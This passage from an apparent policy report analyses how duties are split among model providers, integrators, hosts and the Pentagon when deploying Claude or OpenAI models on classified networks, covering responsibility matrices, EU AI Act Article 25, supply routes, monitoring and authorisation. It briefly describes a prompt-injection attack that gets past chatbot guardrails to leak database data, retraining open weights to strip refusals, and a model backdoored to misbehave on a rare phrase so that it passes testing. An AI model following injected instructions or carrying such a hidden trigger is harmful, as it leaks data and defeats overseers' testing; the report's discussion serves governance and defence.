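| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Responsible |
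| Computing infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |

The first row covers the connection between Claude and the archive of shipping reports. Palantir is accountable for its safety. Government staff do part of the work, such as specifying which folders the model may open. Anthropic and AWS help when asked.

CoSAI's rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Suppose Palantir and the Pentagon's security office were both accountable for the connection. Each could reasonably believe that the other had checked the permissions, and each could blame the other after a leak. If the activity's row names only one accountable party, that party has to notice when the work isn't done, even if several organisations do it. The rule doesn't put all the blame for an accident on one party, because an accident usually involves several rows.

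CoSAI illustrates this with a *prompt injection*, an attack that uses text to make a model disregard its instructions. In its example, the attack gets past a customer service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Each duty falls to one of four parties, and no single party is accountable for the whole leak. The model provider is accountable for the model's vulnerability to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for the isolation that should contain the damage. The application developer is accountable for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and planning its response to incidents.

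CoSAI sometimes breaks its own rule. Its list of the evidence required from each layer names two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers. Each layer contains many components, so splitting it into smaller rows solves most of this. The exception for AI agents is harder to reconcile with the rule. CoSAI grades agents from level 0, where the software only supplies information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across several fields and people review them afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user's organisation is accountable for what the agent does. At levels 2 and 3, the application developer is accountable, and at levels 4 and 5 the developer shares accountability with the agentic platform provider. The user's organisation remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries.

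The most independent agents, whose mistakes may be the hardest to trace, have two accountable parties. Shifting responsibility towards the vendor as agents become more independent is also awkward for a government. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible, and a military could hardly tell the public that a contractor was responsible for an operation because the software needed less supervision. A workable row in the matrix would make the vendor answerable for the agent's technical behaviour and an official answerable for the decision to let it act.

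A RACI chart also doesn't show whether the accountable party can control the task assigned to it. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering, which is sensible for a public chatbot that the provider runs. In a Pentagon contract, the same entry would make Anthropic accountable for filtering that it can't monitor or adjust. The parties should check every "accountable" entry in a borrowed matrix against the control map before they sign it.

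### Rules for deciding who gets a duty

Published responsibility matrices contain default allocations that may not suit an unusual deployment. The parties then need a principle for assigning each duty, and the literature contains three, based on control, information and change.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that accountability should follow factual control, whatever the contracts say. They described an "accountability horizon" in AI supply chains, where each company sees little beyond its immediate suppliers and customers. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) add foresight as a second criterion. They consider who should test AI systems for hacking ability, which depends on the tools and software around a model as well as on the model. They conclude that whoever assembles the combination should test it, because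 that party shapes what the system does and can foresee it. In a Pentagon deployment, that would usually be the integrator.

Providers could abuse a pure control rule by giving up control to shed the duties that come with it. Riegler and colleagues partly address this problem. They treat a provider's own test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone with better tools may elicit more. The provider should therefore publish its test conditions along with the results, and test before release whatever it will be unable to monitor afterwards. They focus mainly on openly downloadable models, but the argument applies equally to a copy of Claude on a secret network. Anthropic cannot monitor that copy after delivery, so it should have heavier testing duties beforehand.

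BSA would assign duties primarily according to what information each company has and whether it is in a position to act on it. Like Reed and colleagues, BSA finds that developers and users each have part of the knowledge, and it adds that integrators know what they changed. It argues that assigning duties on any other basis would be unworkable and would protect people less well. It cites privacy law as a precedent, which sets separate duties for the company that decides why to process data and the company that processes it on instruction.

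Assigning the duty to correct errors to whoever knows about them is persuasive up to a point, but it gives companies a reason not to look for errors, so an integrator may prefer not to measure the error rate. When one organisation knows about an error and another controls the system, it will also usually be easier to share the knowledge than to transfer control. An analyst can report a mistake to Anthropic in an afternoon, but the Pentagon can't acquire the ability to retrain Claude so easily.

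Under the third principle, whoever changes a system takes on duties for the changed version. BSA's *Unpacking the AI Stack* accepts this for integrators, provided that the threshold is high and the duties are proportionate to the change and the risk it introduces. Integrators below the threshold should still tell the next company in the chain what they altered. The rule is attractive to lawyers because a change is easy to identify and date, but it can miss a change of use. If officials approved a tool for summarising reports and analysts start using it to choose which ships to board, the risk rises even though nobody has changed the software.

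In the earlier case, Claude confuses two vessels with similar names. Nobody has changed anything, so the third principle does not help assign responsibility. The analysts have the information and should report the error. Palantir controls the platform and could add a check against the ships' registration numbers. Only Anthropic can train a better version, and the commander can forbid anyone to act on a name without a second source. Dealing with the error therefore involves four duties, and control determines who gets each of them except reporting. This suggests assigning most duties by control, using information to decide who must report to whom, and reopening the matrix whenever the software or its use changes.

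### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a detailed version of the change rule. It places most duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who receives welfare benefits, on the system's provider. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then normally help the new one. The condition about changed purpose covers some changes of use that a purely technical test would miss. For example, a company that turned a general-purpose model into a tool for deciding benefit claims would take on the provider's duties even if it did not modify the model.

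Riegler and colleagues find the Article a poor fit for whoever assembles tools around a model. Its duties begin when a company puts a system on the market or into service, so they may never apply to one it builds only for internal testing. The rule on substantial modification applies only to an existing high-risk system, and a general-purpose model may not be one. The Act's separate rules on general-purpose models give integrators fairly light duties, mostly concerning information.

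Those separate rules have their own test for modifications. In July 2025 the European Commission advised that a company modifying a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a model to a database and a set of tools uses no training compute. Before the Commission settled its guidance, BSA had opposed thresholds based on computing power because they don't track risk, and it worried that they would catch harmless modifications. Riegler and colleagues object that such a threshold misses the assembly of tools that can make a model dangerous.

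These rules are also untested on high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed the obligations for those systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 25 would not apply to a European defence ministry buying a system like the Pentagon's. It could apply if the ministry also used the system for civilian work. Governments can still write the Article 25 rule into their contracts for purely military systems.

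### Where matrices fail, and what their defenders reply

"Shared" is the weakest word in a responsibility matrix, because two organisations can both sign a table with "shared" beside "monitoring" and each expect the other to read the logs. It fills eleven of the twenty cells on the customer's side of CoSAI's summary matrix. *Implementing CCM* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance's guide to its older matrix for cloud services, lists parties being unaware of their own responsibilities among the risks to address.

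Defenders reply that "shared" is shorthand for a more detailed division. CoSAI defines it to mean that both parties have defined, complementary obligations, and its component tables name one accountable party per row. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes duties the parties must carry out together, such as agreeing who owns each control, from duties each must carry out independently, such as keeping an inventory of its own suppliers. The alliance also wants the contract to state exactly which controls the parties share and how. These answers work if people use the detailed documents, but a busy contracting officer may attach only the summary.

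Even detailed guidance can be unclear about how to divide responsibility. The Cloud Security Alliance's control on this subject calls for a policy on the "Shared Security Responsibility Model" (SSRM), but the instructions below it expand SSRM as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management". An integrator that followed the instructions literally could write a sound policy on vetting suppliers without dividing any duties between itself and its customer.

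A more serious gap for governments is authority over use. The Cloud Security Alliance lists the minimum terms a service agreement must contain, including security requirements, logging, change management, rights of audit and termination. The list does not cover who may decide what the model is used for. CoSAI's matrix has a row for "usage policy and admin controls", which makes the customer organisation accountable and marks the model provider as not involved, but this row covers an organisation's rules for its own staff. The matrix has no row for the provider's usage policy, which is what Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over.

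ISACA's article makes the platform company responsible for passing the provider's terms on to customers and for monitoring use so that customers don't breach them. This may work for a firm selling chatbots to shops, but on a classified network Palantir would have to monitor the Pentagon, its own customer, and enforce Anthropic's terms on it.

The power to stop a system is similarly hard to allocate. CoSAI says all autonomous agents must allow immediate human intervention and sets out five levels of it. After a safety violation, for example, the system must be halted within ten seconds on the authority of an "incident commander". This goes further than AI companies' published documents, in which Carlucci and colleagues found that nobody held the power to restrict a deployment. But an incident commander belongs to a company's security response team, not a military chain of command, so CoSAI's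 table can't be used to decide whether that person may halt a system that a ship's captain is relying on.

CoSAI can fairly say that it never meant the framework to cover everything. It presents the framework as a complement to risk standards and regulation, and leaves liability and penalties to law and contracts. The companies that have to sign a security matrix would probably never agree to one that also defined which military operations are acceptable. The government can keep the matrix for security and add its own rows for approving, limiting and stopping each use. It shouldn't assume that somebody has filled in those rows because the security matrix looks complete.

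The remaining objection is that companies and their associations wrote most of these schemes and have an interest in who bears the duties. BSA proposes that a company should not count as a general-purpose model's provider if it builds the model into its own application and doesn't sell it separately, no matter how it has modified the model. That would spare many software companies the heavier obligations. BSA argues that integrators can't answer for training they never saw, and that many of them are small.

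Industry-drafted matrices don't always favour the drafters. CoSAI makes model providers accountable for safety systems, auditability and further training of their models. Outsiders could object to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation Guidelines* (2025) when the draft was released for public review, although a public agency or a small supplier is less likely to have staff free to comment on hundreds of controls. Industry bodies also know the systems better than most officials do. A government can use their matrices as a first draft and look hardest at the rows that give the government a duty but leave a supplier with the means of performing it.

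## Choosing how the model is supplied and what its provider can still see or change

A responsibility matrix can assign a company a duty it cannot perform. Whether the company can perform it depends mostly on where the model runs and who holds its weights, which the parties settle when they choose how to supply the model. When a problem arises, a provider that runs the model as a service can adjust a filter the same afternoon, but one that has handed over a copy may hear of the problem only when somebody reports it.

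### Four supply routes

The most familiar option is a *service run by the provider*, in which the customer sends each request to a system where the provider operates both the model and its safeguards. ChatGPT works this way for the public. For classified work, the model has to run in an accredited cloud, but the provider can still operate the safeguards there if the parties agree.

With a *static copy*, the provider delivers a fixed version of the model, and an integrator or cloud host installs it in the accredited environment. The provider cannot access it afterwards.

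*Open weights* are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Within the terms of the licence, a government can run and retrain them on its own machines without the developer's help.

The remaining route puts a copy of the model on a *device in the field* (the "edge"), such as a drone or a ship's computer. The copy may be closed or open, so this route overlaps with the previous two. Unlike with those routes, the device may be out of contact, and nobody at headquarters can update or stop it until the connection returns.

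| | Service run by the provider | Static copy in an accredited environment | Open weights run by the government | Copy on a device in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update it | Provider | Provider trains a replacement; the government or its contractors install it | Government | Whoever maintains the device, once it connects or returns |
| Who can stop it | Provider, host or government | Government, integrator or host | Government | The operator, or headquarters while a link exists |
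| Who can see requests | Government, and the provider as far as contract and clearances allow | Government and the contractors it permits | Government | The operator; others only from the device's records |
| Who can block requests | Provider, through its filters; the government can add its own | Integrator or government, through filters they add | Government, through filters it adds | Whoever loaded filters onto the device beforehand |
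| Who can retrain it | Provider | Usually only the provider | Government | Whoever may retrain that model before loading it |

A provider-run service suits a customer that wants the newest model and quick repairs. If attackers find a phrasing that defeats the safeguards, the provider can change its filters without waiting for customers to install an update. It can also check, to some extent, whether users follow its usage policy. In return, the government has to give the provider's systems, and perhaps its staff, access to the requests, and accept that a well-meant change could come at a bad time.

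A static copy of the model keeps operations private and doesn't change from day to day, and no supplier can switch it off during a dispute. But the provider can't spot misuse or errors, and a known fault remains until the government installs a replacement.

Only open weights let a government remove a trained refusal without asking the provider. They also suit *air-gapped* servers, which have no connection to outside networks. According to a WIRED article summarised in Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*, OpenAI's tools could not be used for some military work because they were closed and available only online. That changed when the company released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

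The government then has to supply much of the protection itself. In the document that accompanied those models, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass their refusals, and that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. It also said some businesses would need extra safeguards to match those around its own services. A government that retrains a model to refuse less has to decide which of the lost refusals it still wants.

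A copy of the model on a device keeps working when the connection fails. But the model has to fit the device's computer, and whoever loads it must foresee which filters it will need.

An organisation can use several routes at once. A navy might give its analysts a static copy for reading shipping reports and put a small open model on a patrol boat to translate radio messages. Each copy needs its own rows in the control map, because the power to stop the first does not extend to the second.

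### Claude Gov, a copy its provider cannot reach

The best-documented static copy is Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using through partner platforms in March 2025. It can analyse documents marked top secret, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from March 2026. As described earlier, Anthropic's control is limited. The monitor only scores prompts for risk, Anthropic cannot read the scores, and only the contract backs its usage policy, according to the same court's August order.

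The scores are useful only if someone reviews them. Because Anthropic has no access, the government or a contractor has to do this, so the control map should name an office to read the scores and decide how to respond to high ones.

These findings rest on sworn declarations from Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector. The government offered no evidence against them, and its lawyers relied on one of the declarations themselves when they described how the Pentagon tests models. This makes the findings much firmer than a press statement, since the government had every reason to contest them, though an uncontested declaration is still weaker than an engineer's inspection. Anthropic's brief in the related appeal goes into more detail, stating that the company cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes or other monitoring systems once the model is in use. (Probes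 are tools that read a model's internal activity.)

A provider that can't see how its model is used can't confirm or rule out misuse. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the US military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

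### OpenAI's agreement, a service its provider keeps running

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and defended it publicly the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), updated on 2 March, describes an arrangement close to the provider-run service. The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI says it will not put models on edge devices or supply them without safety training. OpenAI operates the safety stack, has "full discretion" over it, and updates the classifiers that look for forbidden uses.

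OpenAI also promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It says the researchers will help improve the systems over time, but doesn't describe them as approving individual requests. A few days later, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

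OpenAI argues that this design enforces its limits better than earlier agreements did, including Anthropic's. It says other companies reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a fair, if harsh, description of the safeguards around Claude Gov, but it leaves out what Anthropic trained into the model itself.

Most of OpenAI's account rests on the company's word, but contract documents support the part about its engineers. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of these documents through a freedom of information lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI to embed engineers in the military to help government staff install and use the system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which run operations in a region or field, and the service and theatre components beneath them.

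The same amendment has a "System Oversight" section, but the government redacted all of it, so outsiders can't check who approves changes to a classifier, whether the Pentagon may refuse them, or how much of the traffic OpenAI sees. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence about their classified work, because The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from those companies.

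| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On partners' platforms, as a static copy | In the cloud only |
| Changes after delivery | Anthropic can make none; a new model must replace the old one | OpenAI says it runs and updates the safety stack |
| Sight of use | Anthropic sees neither prompts nor risk scores | OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines |
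| Blocking | The monitor cannot intervene; trained refusals remain | OpenAI says it controls the guardrails |
| Provider's staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers; the contract papers confirm the engineers |
| Evidence | Sworn declarations that the government did not rebut in court | The company's own account, apart from the engineers |

An engineer posted to a military command may notice things that no classifier could, such as an analyst treating a summary as an order to act. Clearance rules limit what that engineer can tell colleagues back at the company, so the engineer will know more than the company does. OpenAI would need an agreed channel for raising concerns, both within the government and within the company.

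The Pentagon's complaints also seem odd given the two cases. Emil Michael warned in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could alter its model's behaviour in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic had no means of doing. Three days earlier, the Pentagon had signed with OpenAI, which says it can update its classifiers while the service is running. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or the redacted section may limit when OpenAI can make changes. Either way, any company that uses the first supply route has the power Michael warned about.

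### Influence before delivery

Under static supply, a provider can't influence the model after delivery, but it has already shaped the model through training and chosen which version to offer. The argument in the Washington appeal moved towards this earlier influence. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of sensitive defence work. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to set aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and turned to the model's unpredictability, a feature that Axios noted every AI model has (*Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Sharon Swingle, for the government, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

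Katsas then wrote the majority opinion that upheld the label in September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the opinion held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". A month earlier, the California court had seen no basis for suspecting sabotage. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing of the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

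The word "manipulate" can refer to openly building a policy preference into a model or to secretly changing how it behaves. Michael told CNBC that Claude models "pollute" the supply chain because they have a "different policy preference" built in (The Decoder, *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*). He was referring to Anthropic's constitution, a published document of rules on ethics and safety. A buyer can read it, test how the model behaves and reject that version. A concealed change that affects the model's behavior only in some rare situation is much harder to find, so the buyer would want evidence about how the provider trains its models and who can interfere with the training.

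The customer can also influence a model before delivery. The agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025 let the Pentagon give the companies test datasets for military tasks and briefings on missions, partly to inform how they develop their models. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and forecast the risks of their next ones. This gives providers a formal way to warn the customer, which Wei and Shu's design lacks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that she would prefer independent assessment. A government can treat a provider's warnings as leads and have someone else assess the risks.

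The two sides bargain over training most directly when they negotiate the model's refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the released papers include a clause describing "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

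The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the papers marked them as drafts. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The February agreement has the same heading about mission models, but the text beneath it is redacted. Both parties deny the clause and no final text is public, so the papers don't establish that OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI says, however, that the Pentagon asked for it, and a provider mostly has to build a low refusal rate into a model before delivery.

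### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The version on offer may not suit a customer's work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found in the 2025 case mentioned earlier. The commercial Claude model refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government on a fix. Anthropic says it responded promptly, but the issue was still described as "almost resolved" in an email from the negotiations between Amodei and Michael, which began in December 2025. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the record that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic handled it.

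The incident was more a mismatch between product and customer than a struggle over control. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov across all three branches of government, so a civilian agency could consider it as well as the commercial model. An agency can avoid much of the trouble by testing the version on offer with a sample of its real questions before buying.

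The agency also benefits from knowing which safeguard caused a refusal. If a filter outside the model blocked the prompt, its operator can make an exception for that customer, but a refusal that comes from training requires a different model or a new version. Users may not be able to tell the two apart, and if the agency bought the model through a partner, their complaint has to go through that partner before it reaches someone who can. The integrator's logs should therefore record the source of each refusal.

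### Version pinning and testing an update

*Version pinning* ties a system to one identified version of a model, so the model changes only when somebody decides to change it. A static copy is already pinned. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own, although Michael's memorandum also warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed model can still become less useful as ships change names and analysts start asking about new ports, because it can draw only on its training and what the platform supplies.

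To pin a provider-run service to one version, the provider must agree to keep that version running and not to replace it without consent. The pin also needs to cover more than the weights, because if the provider tightens a classifier, it may block a question that the same model answered the day before. The parties should record the model version, the standing instructions, the filters and the scores at which they block, and the tools the model can use.

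A government might let the provider add a filter against a new attack immediately, provided that the provider gives notice and can reverse the change, because the filter loses much of its value if it waits months for approval. A new model should go through a slower approval process because it can alter every answer.

New Claude models already take that slower route, going through the tests by the Pentagon and the cloud companies described earlier. The old model stays in use until the new one has passed and the Pentagon has approved it. The court noted that the government did not dispute that it controls when a future Claude model goes into use.

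A good test for the shipping analysts would put the same few hundred questions to both versions and compare the routes each one reports, the vessels it confuses and the questions it refuses. The testers should check each kind of mistake as well as the average, because a version that writes better summaries overall may be worse at telling similar ship names apart. If the host keeps the old version installed for a while after the change, operators can go back to it when a fault appears.

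Testing is a limited basis for trust because testers see only how a model behaves on the prompts they try. A model trained to misbehave on a rare phrase could behave normally on all of them. The government argued that a future Claude model might carry such hidden vulnerabilities, but it gave the California court no evidence that its existing tests would miss them. Open weights that someone else trained carry the same risk in principle.

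Pinning also has drawbacks. Analysts still have to work with the old version's faults, and they fall behind colleagues outside government who have a newer one. A pin therefore needs a review date. Otherwise the government may keep an old model just because nobody was assigned to test the next one.

### Does cloud-only supply rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under its contract, because the contract covers only cloud deployment and such weapons would need a model running on the edge. Transformer explains that a weapon that makes its own decisions in real time has to carry the model with it, because otherwise it would stop working whenever somebody cut the connection.

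The argument has some merit. A weapon that depends on a distant data centre is a poor choice where an enemy can jam its signals, and the connection gives people a chance to intervene. Drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a cheap computer to identify targets in a split second. A large language model in a data centre is poorly suited to that job.

Anthropic rejects the premise, according to reporting by The Atlantic that Transformer quotes, and The Atlantic's writer called the line between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can belong to networks that include cloud data centres, and a military will want to keep them connected to its best models for as long as it can. A model in the cloud could also carry out most of the *kill chain*, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, even if a program on the drone takes the last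 step, according to The Verge, which drew on a source with knowledge of the companies' negotiations.

OpenAI would reply that it doesn't rely on the cloud alone, and that its classifiers, its staff, the contract and existing law all add protection. The Verge's source doubted the classifiers in particular, because classifiers could not confirm that a person had reviewed the decision to attack. The source also said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block an action the government had deemed legal. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety stack, and the published parts of the contract do not resolve the conflict.

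The claim also covers only the models supplied under that agreement. Two weeks before signing it, OpenAI had a small part in a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, a contest that Anthropic reportedly pitched for too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that two defence companies in the contest would use OpenAI's technology to turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. People familiar with the work said that the technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. MEXC's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *OpenAI selected for $100M Pentagon drone swarm competition*, says that OpenAI was providing only open-source versions of its models. Translating an order is very different from choosing a target, so the contest doesn't show OpenAI breaking its own rule. But anyone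 can put open weights on a device, and a promise about cloud supply doesn't cover them.

Cloud-only supply therefore keeps one company's closed models off the weapon itself, but a model in a data centre can still pick the targets that a weapon attacks. To know whether a person made that decision, somebody has to see the record of who reviewed the target, what they looked at and how long they had. The military keeps those records in its own systems, and neither a prompt classifier nor the choice of supply route can reveal them.

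## Connecting the model to classified data

Whichever supply route the parties choose, the model is little use to the shipping analysts until somebody connects it to their reports. Connecting it requires a security procedure that long predates language models and ends with a government official formally accepting the remaining risk. The procedure works reasonably well for networks and machines, but it is less helpful for some questions specific to models, such as who owns a copy that somebody has retrained on classified documents.

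### The rules in force

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each agency, with its chief information officer, responsible for protecting the agency's systems. Agencies comply by following NIST's Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon applies through DoD Instruction 8510.01. The intelligence community has its own directive, ICD 503.

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a newer process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The old process is still in place, although Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) presented the new one as its successor. CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, keeps a chart of the policies that apply, and its *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, which runs to August 2026, records no replacement for the instruction behind the old process. The official one-page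 diagram of the new process, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, also matches each of its five phases to steps in NIST's framework. In practice a company still works through the NIST steps, with more pressure to automate its evidence and keep monitoring afterwards.

| NIST step | Newer phase | The work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Design | Find an authorising official and learn what that official requires | Programme office |
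| Categorise | Design | Decide how sensitive the data is | Programme office |
| Select | Design | Choose the security controls | Programme office proposes, authorising official agrees |
| Implement | Build | Put the controls in place and collect evidence | Host, integrator and agency |
| Assess | Test | Check that the controls work | Government assessors or an independent contractor |
| Authorise | Onboard | Accept the remaining risk | Authorising official only |
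| Monitor | Operations | Watch for changes and attacks | Agency, integrator and a cybersecurity team |

The programme office is the government team that runs the project. The model provider supplies documents about the model and answers the assessors' questions, but has no step of its own.

### Classification and the choice of environment

If the entire archive of shipping reports is classified as secret, the programme office needs an environment accredited for Impact Level 6, which a host such as AWS can supply.

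The choice of which folders to connect affects how many officials must authorise the system. Intelligence agencies usually hold raw intercepts, for example, as *sensitive compartmented information*, a category with extra restrictions that protect sources and methods. A Pentagon official's authority doesn't cover this category, according to *Outpaced*, Carroll's (2026) study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If someone adds raw intercepts to the archive, the system therefore needs a second authorisation from the intelligence community, unless the official holds delegated powers from both sides. Carroll expects a second authorisation to be needed more often as AI systems combine intelligence with operational data.

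Each assessment under the framework covers people, procedures and technology together, for one mission. An official's authorisation of Claude on Palantir's platform for sorting maintenance records therefore does not extend to the shipping analysts. Carroll finds that programme managers and contractors commonly mistake a cloud's provisional authorisation, or another programme's approval, for blanket permission.

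Finding an authorising official can take months. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, divided by subjects such as aircraft, finance and logistics, and the Pentagon has no central directory of them. At least one programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, faced a backlog of more than a year. Some programmes and contractors go "authorising official shopping", looking for anyone willing to take them on. Carroll notes that this rewards choosing whoever asks for the least paperwork. A control map should record who picked the official, since that choice can affect how strict the review is.

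### Inherited, shared and system-specific controls

NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000 security controls, and several hundred apply to a typical military or intelligence system. The programme office sets aside the controls that the system inherits from its platform and divides the shared ones. The rest are *system-specific*, and the people building the system must implement them.

Software designed to run on a pre-secured platform can inherit more than 80 per cent of its required controls, according to Carroll, who names Palantir's Foundry among the commercial platforms. This is a researcher's figure, not an official count. With a baseline of 400 controls, fewer than 80 would be left for the application itself. The percentage of controls inherited is a poor measure of how much risk is removed, because the remaining controls would include those that matter most for a language model,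 such as which documents it may fetch and which tools it may use.

Inherited evidence also goes out of date. A programme often has to copy the host's assessment into its own file by hand, and the copy doesn't change when the host is reassessed, so the official may be relying on last year's assessment.

Event logging is a good example of a shared control, because no single party can see everything worth recording. For the shipping system, a sensible split would be:

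| Party | Its part of the logging control |
|---|---|
| Host (AWS) | Record who reaches the machines and storage, and protect those records from tampering |
| Integrator (Palantir) | Record who asked what, which model and version ran, which passages it received and which filters applied |
| Agency | Decide what the others must record and for how long, hold the logs, and name the people who review them |

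The integrator's entry largely follows Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, a commentary by Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions. The table has no row for Anthropic because the company can't see the prompts.

### Testing, authorisation and monitoring

Assessors then check whether the controls work. According to Carroll, this can mean anything from a phone call to a physical audit, and few assessors understand the software and the threats as well as the mission. In Carroll's hypothetical drone programme, the assessor has a week or two and has never worked with AI. The assessor asks for some documents that nobody can produce because of how the model works, and the engineers spend weeks translating between the assessor's vocabulary and their own.

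The Pentagon tried to narrow that gap in July 2025 by issuing the second version of a guide to tailoring the framework for AI systems (DoD, 2025). *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), signed in June, gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Until assessors have such methods, the parties should agree on the model-specific tests themselves. For the shipping system, they should plant a report containing hidden instructions to see whether Claude follows them, and have a user with few permissions try to extract text from a closed folder.

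An independent contractor can carry out the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. That official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. An authorisation can last up to three years, but an official may grant only one year if the programme has no funding beyond that. Carroll thinks the incentives favour delay, because officials can be blamed if a system they approve leaks, but not for asking for more documents. Congress has tried to change this through section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which introduced mandatory timelines, appeals against delay and a requirement to explain delays in writing. The section doesn't bind intelligence agencies.

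Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll finds it among the least consistently executed parts of the framework. The newer process tries to automate it. It also gives a particular person the power to stop a system, which AI companies' published policies often fail to do. In the Pentagon's diagram, a watch officer at the *cybersecurity service provider*, the team that defends the network, decides whether to disconnect a high-risk system. But the officer acts on threats to the network, and a security dashboard might not show that Claude has started confusing two vessels with similar names.

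The parties should also name that team in writing. A 2024 Pentagon memorandum set out who performs cybersecurity for cloud services on behalf of the mission owner. It expired in February 2025, took effect again that July, and was due to expire again in February 2026. CSIAC's log lists no further extension, so a contract that cites the memorandum instead of naming the team may rely on an expired document.

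### Prompts, outputs and retrained weights

A secret system sits in an *enclave*, a section of a network with its own security boundary. Wilcom advises keeping the model inside the enclave so that prompts and outputs never cross a boundary nobody controls. Outputs need protection because a summary of a secret report is normally secret too. Prompts need the same care because a question about one cargo ship reveals that the navy is interested in it, even if no report mentions the ship.

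Connecting a model to classified data makes it harder for the provider to improve the model, because an analyst can't email Anthropic a classified conversation in which Claude went wrong. Somebody has to turn the failure into an unclassified example, perhaps by replacing the real ships with invented ones, or show it to a provider employee who holds a clearance. Contracts need to name the person who does that rewriting, or the feedback probably won't reach the provider.

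*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon instruction for unclassified work that took effect on 8 September. Staff may not enter non-public code or documentation into AI services that the department neither hosts nor has approved. For approved services used in software development, officials want contractual guarantees that suppliers will not train public or other outside models on government data and prompts. The instruction concerns software development, but a contract for the shipping analysts should include the same guarantee.

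*Fine-tuning* adapts an existing model for use inside the enclave by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as ten years of shipping reports. A model can memorise passages from its training data, and nobody can reliably find and delete them afterwards. It is therefore sensible to protect the new weights as strictly as the most sensitive document used to train them. They then have to stay in the enclave, and the provider can't use them to improve its commercial product.

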